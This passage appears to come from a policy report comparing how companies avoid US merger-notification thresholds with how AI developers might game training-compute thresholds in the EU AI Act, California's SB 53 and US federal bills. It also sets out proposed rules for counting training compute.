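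Reported transactions fell to 2,376 in fiscal 2001 and 1,187 in fiscal 2002, a drop of 76% in two years. Part of the drop came from the end of the dot-com boom, when companies did fewer deals of every size. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann separated the effect of this slump from that of the rule change. He compared newly exempted deals with deals above $50 million, which the slump also affected but companies still had to report. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are the most likely to reduce competition, with all other mergers.

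Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among those deals, compared with other mergers of the same size, and Wollmann found no matching rise among the larger deals. Avoiding the filing fee and the waiting period can't easily explain this, because every exempt company avoided them, whether or not it was buying a competitor. Wollmann attributes essentially the whole increase to companies responding to reduced scrutiny.

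The agencies could still sue to stop a $30 million merger, but they no longer heard about it in time. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold has the same weakness. The study also suggests that counting the harmful deals an agency stops will understate what notification achieves, because some companies never attempt a deal they would have to report.

Several limits affect how far Wollmann's study applies elsewhere. It measures how many mergers took place, not whether prices rose afterwards. Industry codes are a rough guide to competition, since two hospitals in distant cities share a code but don't compete for patients. Many small private deals never disclose a price, so the study can't sort them by value. It also covers only one threshold increase in one country, and can't show whether lowering a threshold would reverse the effect. Merger filings are reviewed by an agency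 that can go to court. That review was probably what deterred mergers, so a notice that nobody reads would have much less effect.

Even so, the result is a warning for the EU. On Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2026, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would exclude 53 of 77 models, or 69%. Providers of those models would be freed from their other duties as well as the duty to notify. If they respond as merging companies did, models between the two thresholds will become riskier than the ones the Commission sees there today, so its current files would understate the risk from the models it stopped overseeing.

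### Yearly indexing

Congress also indexed the merger threshold to US gross national product. Since 2005 the FTC has adjusted the $50 million figure each year in proportion to the change in GNP since fiscal 2003. The threshold has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, up from $126.4 million the year before. It can also fall, as it did in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million, after the pandemic shrank the economy.

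An inflation index would have produced a lower threshold, about $88 million, because gross national product also reflects real growth. Congress in effect chose to keep the threshold steady relative to the size of the economy, so that agencies wouldn't receive more and more filings as the country got richer. It accepted that larger deals, even after adjusting for inflation, would go unreported over time.

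Indexing works here partly because a statistical office calculates the index and no merging company can influence it. The changes are also small, so they don't suddenly exempt many deals as the 2001 change did, and the update each January doesn't need political agreement. AI has no comparable index. Chip prices are easy to track, but indexing to them would only raise the threshold. Algorithmic progress would lower it, but estimates of that progress are rough and depend on which tasks researchers measure. A formula combining the two would move the threshold by large amounts each year based on disputed numbers. Somebody therefore has to use judgment, and AI laws differ considerably on who does.

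### Who can change an AI threshold

| Rule | Who can change the number | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US merger threshold | FTC, by a formula in the statute | It changes anyway |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | It stays the same |
| California, 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | It stays the same |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | A Commerce Department official, who may raise it by rule | It stays the same |
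| Federal bill at 10^26 with Energy Department oversight | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | It stays the same |

Of the AI laws in force, the EU's AI Act has the most flexible arrangement for changing its threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so the Commission can move the number either way.

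The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, and described the choice as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. Waiting has some merit, because a provider planning a run for next year needs to know what rule will apply, and the Commission can handle single cases by designating a model or accepting a rebuttal. But the Act requires the Commission to act "when necessary" and sets no date, so it can delay without consequence.

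California did the opposite, setting firm dates for review but giving the reviewer little power. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns. At the same time, they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and stopped covering models below the compute threshold. Instead of the Attorney General redefining terms, the Department of Technology must review the definitions and send the legislature its recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Any change then needs a new statute, which the governor can veto.

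Under the text published by the California Department of Technology, reviewers must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. They must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are close to those for a good trigger, but they omit resistance to gaming, which verifiability partly covers. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a federal threshold of 10^25 would put pressure on California to lower its own from 10^26.

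In its comments on the draft policy report that preceded the law, LawAI, a legal research group, recommended four ways to keep such definitions current: a clause stating the law's purpose, periodic reviews, a capable body to make the updates, and enough information and expertise for that body to do the job. California has the purpose clause and the reviews but gave nobody the power to update the definitions. The EU gave a capable body that power, and could benefit from a deadline like California's.

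The bills in Congress are mostly more rigid. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. A power only to raise them would spare a growing number of ordinary developers but couldn't respond to strong models that need less compute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, with a threshold of 10^26. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it.

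Developers can plan around the date a new threshold takes effect. If a regulator announces in March that the threshold will rise in July, a developer may delay a run by four months to avoid the notice. If the regulator announces a cut, the developer may rush to start beforehand. A simple transitional rule removes most of the benefit of this timing by applying the lower of the two thresholds to any run that is under way, or already planned and funded, between the announcement and the date the change takes effect.

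### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

When Anthropic endorsed California's bill in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might not cover some powerful models. The choice of number became a political dispute in Washington in 2026, and that June Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed 10^25 for federal law. The rules would cover only developers that also had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make more sense.

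On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the number the next day in a post asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that as written the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small developers,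 so the rule would favour the companies already in the lead (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The EconoTimes article puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at $7 million or less, which a well-funded startup can afford. Whether the bill would burden that startup depends on the size test. If the bill keeps the framework's version, a company with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no obligations, however much compute it used. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article in a Chinese business publication, estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both parts of the test. Sacks did write "eventually", and he has a better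 case there because the revenue figure would rise only with inflation while AI revenue grows much faster. More companies would pass it each year unless the agency changed it.

The case for raising the threshold to 10^26 is weaker than the 10^27 figure suggests. EconoTimes gives no source for that figure, and according to McCandlish, a threshold of 10^26 could miss most of Anthropic's recent models. A lower compute threshold with a company-size test covers those models and still exempts small companies, though, like any size test, it also exempts the rare small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

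Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak, mostly for reasons other than compute. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. On this view, the power to update matters more than the starting figure. The history of the merger threshold supports this view, since Congress left that threshold unchanged for 24 years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the wording on state laws.

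Much of the dispute exists because a single number determines who must meet a heavy set of duties. Sacks's argument about costs is strong against the duties in Anthropic's framework, which would require outside evaluation, a risk report every six months and a security programme, but weak against a form that states a run's planned compute and start date. A rule can use 10^25 or less for the notice and a higher figure, or a size test, for the expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act already separates its duties in roughly this way. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, any developer that passes the compute threshold must provide transparency and incident reports from that day, whatever its revenue, while only about five companies would have to retain a licensed outside verifier.

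## How companies restructure deals to avoid a merger filing

Companies have had to report large US mergers since 1978, and they have found several ways to avoid doing so. Economists and enforcement agencies have studied most of them.

### Deals priced just below the threshold

If companies adjust prices to avoid filing, deals should cluster just below the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals there than expected.

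The three researchers tested whether the pile-up of deals just below the filing threshold could have an innocent cause, such as a preference for round numbers. They describe the results in a 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, using US deals from 2001 to 2019. The threshold changes every year, and the pile-up moves with it. Deals don't cluster below the following year's threshold, and they don't cluster at all in the hotel and real estate industries, where companies never have to file.

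A seller who accepts a lower price usually wants something in return. In these deals the buyer more often pays entirely in cash, keeps the target's chief executive, and extends the insurance that protects the target's directors. Buyers also use earnouts more often, which are payments that depend on how the target performs after the sale. An earnout's worth is unknown at signing, so the buyer has some freedom to choose a value that keeps the total below the threshold.

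Retail prices rose after such deals. Rival companies' shares also rose more when the merging companies were direct competitors. Investors probably expected weaker competition, since a merger that made a competitor more efficient would normally hurt its rivals, though some may have hoped for a takeover bid for the rival.

A regulator couldn't run the same test on AI training runs. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, so perhaps one or two would fall within a few per cent of the threshold, too few to detect a 40% excess. Developers also don't report runs below the threshold.

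Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any sale. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same type of disease that worked by the same mechanism. Before a sale, overlapping projects developed at about the same rate as projects whose buyers had no overlap. Afterward, they were 23.4% less likely to show further development. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where the buyer had most to lose. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that in 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, the buyer wanted to shut down a future competitor.

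Most drug start-ups are too small to meet the Act's test of company size, so their buyers need to file only above a second, higher threshold, originally $200 million and now $535.5 million. Overlapping deals clustered in the 5% just below this threshold, while other deals did not. Of the drugs in deals just below the threshold, 1.8% eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those just above. There was no significant difference around a made-up threshold based on $150 million, so the slightly lower price probably doesn't explain the gap.

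The difference rests on only a few launches, though. The published percentages and test statistics fit 2 launches among 112 drugs below the threshold and 6 among 66 above it. With one more launch below the threshold, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The clustering is better evidence of gaming, because deals clustered below the threshold only when the buyer had a competitor to remove.

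Deals below the threshold can also do harm without any gaming. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied unreported mergers whose targets were public companies, which leaves little room to manipulate the price. Research spending and patenting were lower after these mergers than after others, and competition weakened. Even an effective anti-avoidance rule would not reach these deals.

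### Many small purchases

In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe the acquisitions they had completed from 2010 to 2019 without filing. They listed 819, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions*. The FTC focused on the 616 worth at least $1 million, an average of about twelve a year per company.

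Ninety-four of the 616 deals exceeded the size threshold, but going ahead without a filing can be lawful because other exemptions exist. Of the remaining 522, three would have crossed the threshold if the price had included debts the buyer took on, and nine if it had included deferred pay for founders and key staff. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this kind of deal an avoidance strategy. But these 12 deals are only about 2% of the 522, and most of the others were small. About two-thirds of all 616 were worth $25 million or less.

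The FTC did not count hiring deals among the 616, so the study doesn't measure how much the five companies gained by recruiting whole teams. Commissioner Noah Phillips cautioned that the study does not determine whether particular deals harmed competition.

Dialysis provides much better evidence of how small deals can add up. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics near home, and a local market may have only two. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) values a typical clinic at about $4 million. With the filing threshold at $92 million, one chain could buy 22 clinics from another without filing.

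Wollmann tracked more than 4,300 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them reportable. He measured the effect on each local market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If three companies each have a third of the patients, a merger of two of them raises the index by 2 × 33.3 × 33.3, or about 2,200 points.

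When a reportable deal would have left one or two owners in the market, the FTC almost always made the buyer give up the clinic. For exempt deals, it almost never did, even when one company ended up with every clinic in the area. Wollmann estimates in a 2026 summary for Microeconomic Insights that, other things being equal, exemption cut the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality. After exempt deals that greatly concentrated a local market, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann used a model of the industry to estimate that requiring companies to report every dialysis deal would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves out the companies' own filing costs and depends on the value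 assigned to a year of life, but costs would have to be more than 200 times higher to cancel the benefit.

### Adding purchases together

The merger rules stop the simplest kind of splitting with an aggregation rule. A buyer must add the shares it already holds in a company to those it wants to buy, and compare the total with the threshold. For example, a buyer with $80 million of a company's shares may want another $60 million. Neither amount reaches the current $133.9 million threshold, but the total is $140 million, so the buyer must file before the second purchase. A parent company and everything it controls count as one buyer, so using two subsidiaries doesn't help. For assets such as factories, the buyer adds up purchases from the same seller within 180 days.

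Companies can still find splits that the rule doesn't cover. In an official example from the 2010 edition of the FTC's rules, a seller owns twenty hardware stores, each a separate company. The seller signs five contracts with the same buyer, each selling four stores for a total of $12 million, and the sales close on five successive days. Together they come to $60 million, above the $50 million threshold in the example. But once a store is sold it no longer belongs to the seller, so the aggregation rule doesn't add earlier sales to later ones.

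The rule also doesn't combine purchases from different sellers. A dialysis company that buys independent clinics one at a time may never have to file. Australia, which made merger notification compulsory in 2026, covers this case by adding the target's sales to those of similar businesses that the buyer acquired in the previous three years.

### Disregarding the device

The FTC's general anti-avoidance rule, 16 CFR 801.90, covers splits like the hardware stores. If the parties use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act, the agencies ignore it and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. They would treat the five contracts as one sale, which the parties should have reported.

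Avoidance is hard to define. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that setting a price just below the threshold is lawful even if the parties do it expressly to escape filing, because the buyer really has paid less and the substance of the deal is below the threshold. Most of the clustering that Kepler and colleagues found may therefore be legal.

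The FTC's staff have become stricter about other structures. A lawyer's 1998 letter to the FTC records the staff's view that one structure didn't break the rule, even though the parties seemed to have chosen it to avoid filing. In 2020 the staff adopted a "but for" test, under which they ask whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait. The test allows a structure that saves tax, even if it also delays a filing.

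The FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* applied the new approach to special dividends, in which the target pays cash to its own shareholders shortly before the sale so that the buyer pays a lower price. It withdrew 2003 staff guidance under which such dividends could never be avoidance devices.

The agencies have rarely used the rule, and mostly in clear cases. In 1987 the British company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, when the threshold was $15 million. Beazer then formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. None of the three held half of the partnership, so under the rules it had no parent and was too small to have to file. Beazer had arranged in advance to take over its partners' shares later. It paid $760,000 to settle in 1992.

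### Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems

Canon and Toshiba used the most elaborate device of this kind. In 2015 Toshiba disclosed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and it decided to sell its medical equipment subsidiary. It needed the proceeds in its accounts by 31 March 2016, the end of its financial year. Canon was still negotiating in late February, which left too little time for merger reviews in the United States and elsewhere. The complaint in the Justice Department's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) sets out what the two companies did next:

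1. They had a law firm create a shell company, MS Holding, with about $300 in capital.
2. On 15 March Toshiba exchanged its shares in the subsidiary for 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to buy about 135 million ordinary shares.
3. On 17 March MS Holding paid Toshiba about $900 for the 20 voting shares.
4. The same day, Canon agreed to pay about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. The payment was non-refundable, even if an antitrust authority later stopped Canon from using the options.
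5. In December, after filing and waiting, Canon exercised the options for 100 yen, or about a dollar. The subsidiary then bought back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price.

No step in March, taken alone, required a filing. MS Holding's purchase was far below the threshold. Canon had bought no voting shares, and a buyer doesn't have to report options until it exercises them.

The Justice Department relied on the deal's purpose and its substance. As evidence of purpose, it quoted the companies' statement that a purchase of voting shares "simply was not possible" before the year's end because of the merger reviews. To judge the substance, it asked who gained or lost when the subsidiary's value changed. Because MS Holding would get the same price whatever happened, the department concluded that the company was holding the shares for Canon, which had therefore owned the business since 17 March.

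The companies settled in June 2019 for $2.5 million each and had to set up compliance programmes (FTC, 2019). The complaint had sought at least $6.36 million from each. FTC staff later wrote that Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy may have been legitimate but was no defence, because Toshiba gained that benefit by delaying the filing.

The case may have made later buyers more careful. When Novo Nordisk proposed in 2025 to pay $6 billion up front for the drug developer Metsera and file afterwards, the FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers to warn them about the structure. Pfizer, which had already cleared its review, bought Metsera instead.

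### Licence-and-hire deals in AI

The largest technology companies have since found a deal structure that is harder to challenge, in which they hire a start-up's staff and license its models instead of buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, including two of its three founders. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. That August Google took a similar licence from Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and hired its two founders, who had left Google in 2021.

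Nvidia's deal with Groq was much bigger. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models, a market in which it could have challenged Nvidia. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, president and core engineers, without buying the company. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, and HSF Kramer at $20 billion. Investors had valued Groq at about $7 billion before the deal, less than half of either price, according to 许 in *规避反垄断审查*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

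It didn't have to file, because the FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset under the merger rules, and the Act doesn't cover hiring.

US agencies responded slowly. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that his agency was examining whether companies design such deals to avoid review. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March, suggesting it had broken the anti-avoidance rule. In September the New York Times reported that the Justice Department had been investigating the Groq deal since shortly after its announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine but probably won't try to reverse the deal, and it may decide that Nvidia did nothing wrong. The companies have kept structuring deals this way. In August 2026 the same Chinese site reported that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion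 for a licence to the AI start-up Poolside's models, invest another $1 billion in the company and take on more than 100 of its staff.

HSF Kramer doubts that the anti-avoidance rule applies to these deals. Groq still runs a cloud service and can license its technology to others, and unlike Beazer and Canon, Nvidia hasn't arranged to take over the rest later. Warren and Blumenthal reply that other companies have little reason to license the technology once the engineers who would have improved it are gone.

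The "but for" test seems to favour the senators, since speed and freedom from review are obvious reasons to structure a deal this way. But proving purpose only lets the agencies disregard the deal's form and apply the Act to its substance. If the substance is still a non-exclusive licence and some job contracts, the parties had nothing to report. The Justice Department would also have to show that Nvidia in effect acquired Groq's business. Stanciuc (2026), reporting for the technology site The Next Web, expects this to be difficult because a non-exclusive licence transfers no control. HSF Kramer concedes that the case would be different if a start-up granted its licence and then dissolved, because nobody else could then use the technology.

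The FTC could avoid arguing about a deal's purpose by changing what companies must report. It did this in 2013 for certain drug patent licences, and the courts rejected the industry's challenge. A similar change could cover any future licence that comes with the hiring of a large share of the licensor's staff.

### Call-in powers and the Illumina ruling

A call-in power lets a regulator require notice of a deal below the filing threshold, or review it. US agencies don't have this power, but they can still sue over an unreported merger.

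Merger filing is voluntary in the UK, so for most deals the Competition and Markets Authority relies on its power to call them in for review. In 2024 it reviewed the Microsoft–Inflection deal and decided that the staff, licence and know-how together amounted to a business that Microsoft had taken over. To reach that decision, it did not need to establish why Microsoft had chosen a licence. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

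The European Commission tried to create a call-in power by reinterpreting an existing rule. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer a deal to the Commission even if it falls below the EU's thresholds. The drafters mainly had in mind countries without a merger law. In 2021 the Commission began to encourage countries to refer deals that their own laws didn't cover either. In the first case, Illumina, the main maker of gene-sequencing machines, was buying Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the companies didn't have to file anywhere in the EU.

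France and five other countries referred Illumina's purchase of Grail to the European Commission. Illumina completed the deal while the review was still open, and the Commission fined it €432 million and ordered it to sell Grail. In September 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a country can't refer a deal that its own authority has no power to review. The court reasoned that thresholds exist so that companies can tell in advance whether they must file, and that the Commission's reading of the law would have removed that certainty. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Illumina had already spun Grail off.

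The ruling soon led seven countries to withdraw their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection. The Commission had considered the deal a merger, but it dropped the matter after the withdrawals.

Countries can still pass their own call-in laws, and several have, including Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden. Italy's authority can demand a notice up to six months after a deal closes if it sees a concrete risk to competition and the companies are large enough. In 2024 it used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the Commission, which approved it. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

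The AI Act itself gives the Commission the power to designate AI models below the compute threshold, so this power resembles Italy's law more than the Commission's reading of Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation.

### What the regulator has to prove

| Legal answer | What the regulator must show | Proof of purpose? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | The total that one buyer holds in a target or has bought from a seller | No | A series of purchases from different sellers |
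| Ownership by substance | Who gains or loses when the target's value changes | No | Deals in which the target stays independent |
| Anti-avoidance rule (16 CFR 801.90) | That the parties chose the form to avoid or delay filing, and that the substance was reportable | Yes | Real price cuts, and forms the Act doesn't cover |
| Wider definition of a reportable deal | That the deal fits the definition | No | The next form that companies devise |
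| Call-in power | That the deal meets conditions set in advance, such as company size or a risk to competition | No | Deals that the regulator never hears about |

Proof that a scheme was meant to avoid a filing is easiest to find when two companies have to agree on it. Canon and Toshiba exchanged drafts through their lawyers, briefed the shell company's shareholders and described their time problem in writing. A developer that splits a training run may not need agreement from anyone outside its engineering team, and it can usually give a technical reason for training in stages. Notification requirements for training runs should therefore rely mainly on an aggregation rule that applies regardless of motive, with an anti-avoidance rule for schemes the drafters didn't foresee.

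## Counting training compute and adding split runs together

Under merger law, regulators can add up purchases with little argument about the unit, because buyers and sellers agree on prices in dollars. Training compute has no accepted accounting standard, so regulators must define which operations count before they can add the parts of a training effort together. A developer that dislikes the definition may move its work into operations that aren't counted.

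### Two ways to estimate a run

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used

Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of an Nvidia H100, and the developer gets 40% of that peak on average. Ninety days is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, so the total is

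25,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly eight times the EU threshold and 22% below California's.

The share of peak speed is the hardest number to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and large language-model runs typically reach 20% to 60% of peak. The same chips would deliver 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% and 1.2 × 10^26 at 60%, passing California's threshold at about 51%. Developers measure this share closely once training begins, because idle chips are expensive, but beforehand they can only forecast it.

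The model method counts six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2.6 × 10^13 operations, which also comes to 7.8 × 10^25.

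Some designs need a correction. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each token, so the developer counts only the active ones. Very long training texts add some work that the formula ignores. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. The EU's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published this study by outside experts, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. (Heim also wrote the 2024 paper on compute thresholds with Koessler.)

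Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Near a threshold, that difference can determine whether a company files. If the hardware method gives 1.3 × 10^25 and the model method gives 9.3 × 10^24, only the first is above the EU's threshold. The Commission lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, provided they document their assumptions, so a provider in this position has an incentive to choose the model method.

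Erben and colleagues would make developers report both estimates and compare the geometric mean with the threshold. In the example the mean is 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider would have to notify. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower when the two estimates differ, so a drafter copying the proposal would have to pick one. For a notification duty, using the higher estimate seems simpler. It would lead to a few unnecessary notices, but filing one takes little work, and developers would gain nothing by choosing the method that gives the lower figure.

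### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store numbers with 32, 16, 8 or fewer binary digits. Halving the number of digits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second, with little harm to the finished model. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that moves a planned run from 16 to 8 digits finishes in about half the time but reports the same total. If it keeps the same chips running for the full 90 days instead, the total in the example doubles to about 1.6 × 10^26, because the chips do twice as much training.

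Discounting low-precision operations would be a mistake, since models trained with equal FLOP at 16-bit and 32-bit precision perform almost equally well. California's law avoids a related gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a provider that trained largely with integers could argue that its integer operations don't count.

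Erben and colleagues would allow an exception for designs that replace most multiplications with simple additions. They calculate that the six operations in the formula could fall to 0.16, about a 38-fold reduction. They base this figure on the energy the arithmetic uses, but an addition is still an operation. A drafter should count each addition as one operation, or the formula would leave out most of the training compute of a model that may be just as capable.

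### What the EU and California count

California counts later training stages along with the original run, but the text that AGORA reproduces has no rule on synthetic data, failed runs or distillation. Developers will have to interpret the text on these points themselves until a court or the legislature settles them.

The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. They set a general rule of counting all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, then list exclusions.

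| Computation | EU guidelines | California | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count | Count, except work done only to reduce risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | No rule | Count only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training | Count |
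| Synthetic data that others have published | Exclude | No rule | Exclude | Exclude |
| Failed runs and rejected candidates | Mostly exclude | No rule | Exclude | Count |
| Tests of the model | Exclude | No rule | Exclude | Count, except tests done only for safety |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Exclude | No rule | Exclude | Count |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Published synthetic data is exempt because a developer often can't tell it from human writing.

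The guidelines' counting annex has no entry for reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers it. That rule should count the model's practice attempts as well as the adjustments made afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models search less heavily than AlphaGo Zero, but they also learn to reason by producing long attempts, most of which may be wrong.

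Failed runs are harder to classify. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research. A failed pre-training run whose weights the developer discards seems to fit that exclusion. But developers also train several candidate models and keep the best, and the Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples would apply equally well to those candidates. Ten candidates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each add up to 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold, while training the chosen model alone uses only a fifth of it.

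Counting every abandoned experiment would make a careless laboratory cross the threshold sooner than an efficient one with an equally strong model. A narrower clause would exclude a failed run unless the developer later uses its weights, data or outputs. It would count rejected candidates only when the developer trained several models in order to choose among them. The clause would also stop a developer from excluding the first stage of a run by relabelling it a failed experiment and then using its weights.

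### Two proposals for accounting rules

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out seven principles meant to make gaming harder. They start by counting everything a developer spends on a project, including curating data, training a larger model for distillation and trying out branches that it later abandons. They object that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, leaves out abandoned branches. They cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of narrow accounting. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned.

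Their principles exempt two things from the count. One is anything openly available that the developer got free from others, since its training compute is often impossible to find out and anyone could use it. The other is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering illegal images out of the training data, because counting it could discourage developers from doing it. The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that an auditor can check, set independent thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates to the thresholds and accounting standards.

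Erben and colleagues also include everything by default, but only within computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to the model's current state. Developers could leave out smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

The 20% allowance would save paperwork, but it excludes some of the most productive training. Reinforcement learning made up about 17% of DeepSeek R1-Zero's training compute, so it would have fitted within the allowance, yet it accounted for most of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition. A regulator could ask the developer to include such training, but only after learning that it had happened. The allowance also in effect raises the threshold by a quarter, since a developer that used 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 20% and report 9.9 × 10^24. A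 smaller allowance that never covers reinforcement learning would avoid most of these problems.

The two proposals also disagree about whether to count safety training. Erben and colleagues would count it like any other training, because methods that make a model safer often make it more capable too, and developers would be tempted to describe ordinary training as safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt it but, to guard against that temptation, require a written justification that an auditor can check. The amounts of compute involved suggest that the exemption is unnecessary. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train Tülu 405B to prefer better answers, a common technique in safety training, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. No developer will skip safety training to save a hundred-thousandth of its total compute, so a drafter can count training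 of every kind and exclude testing.

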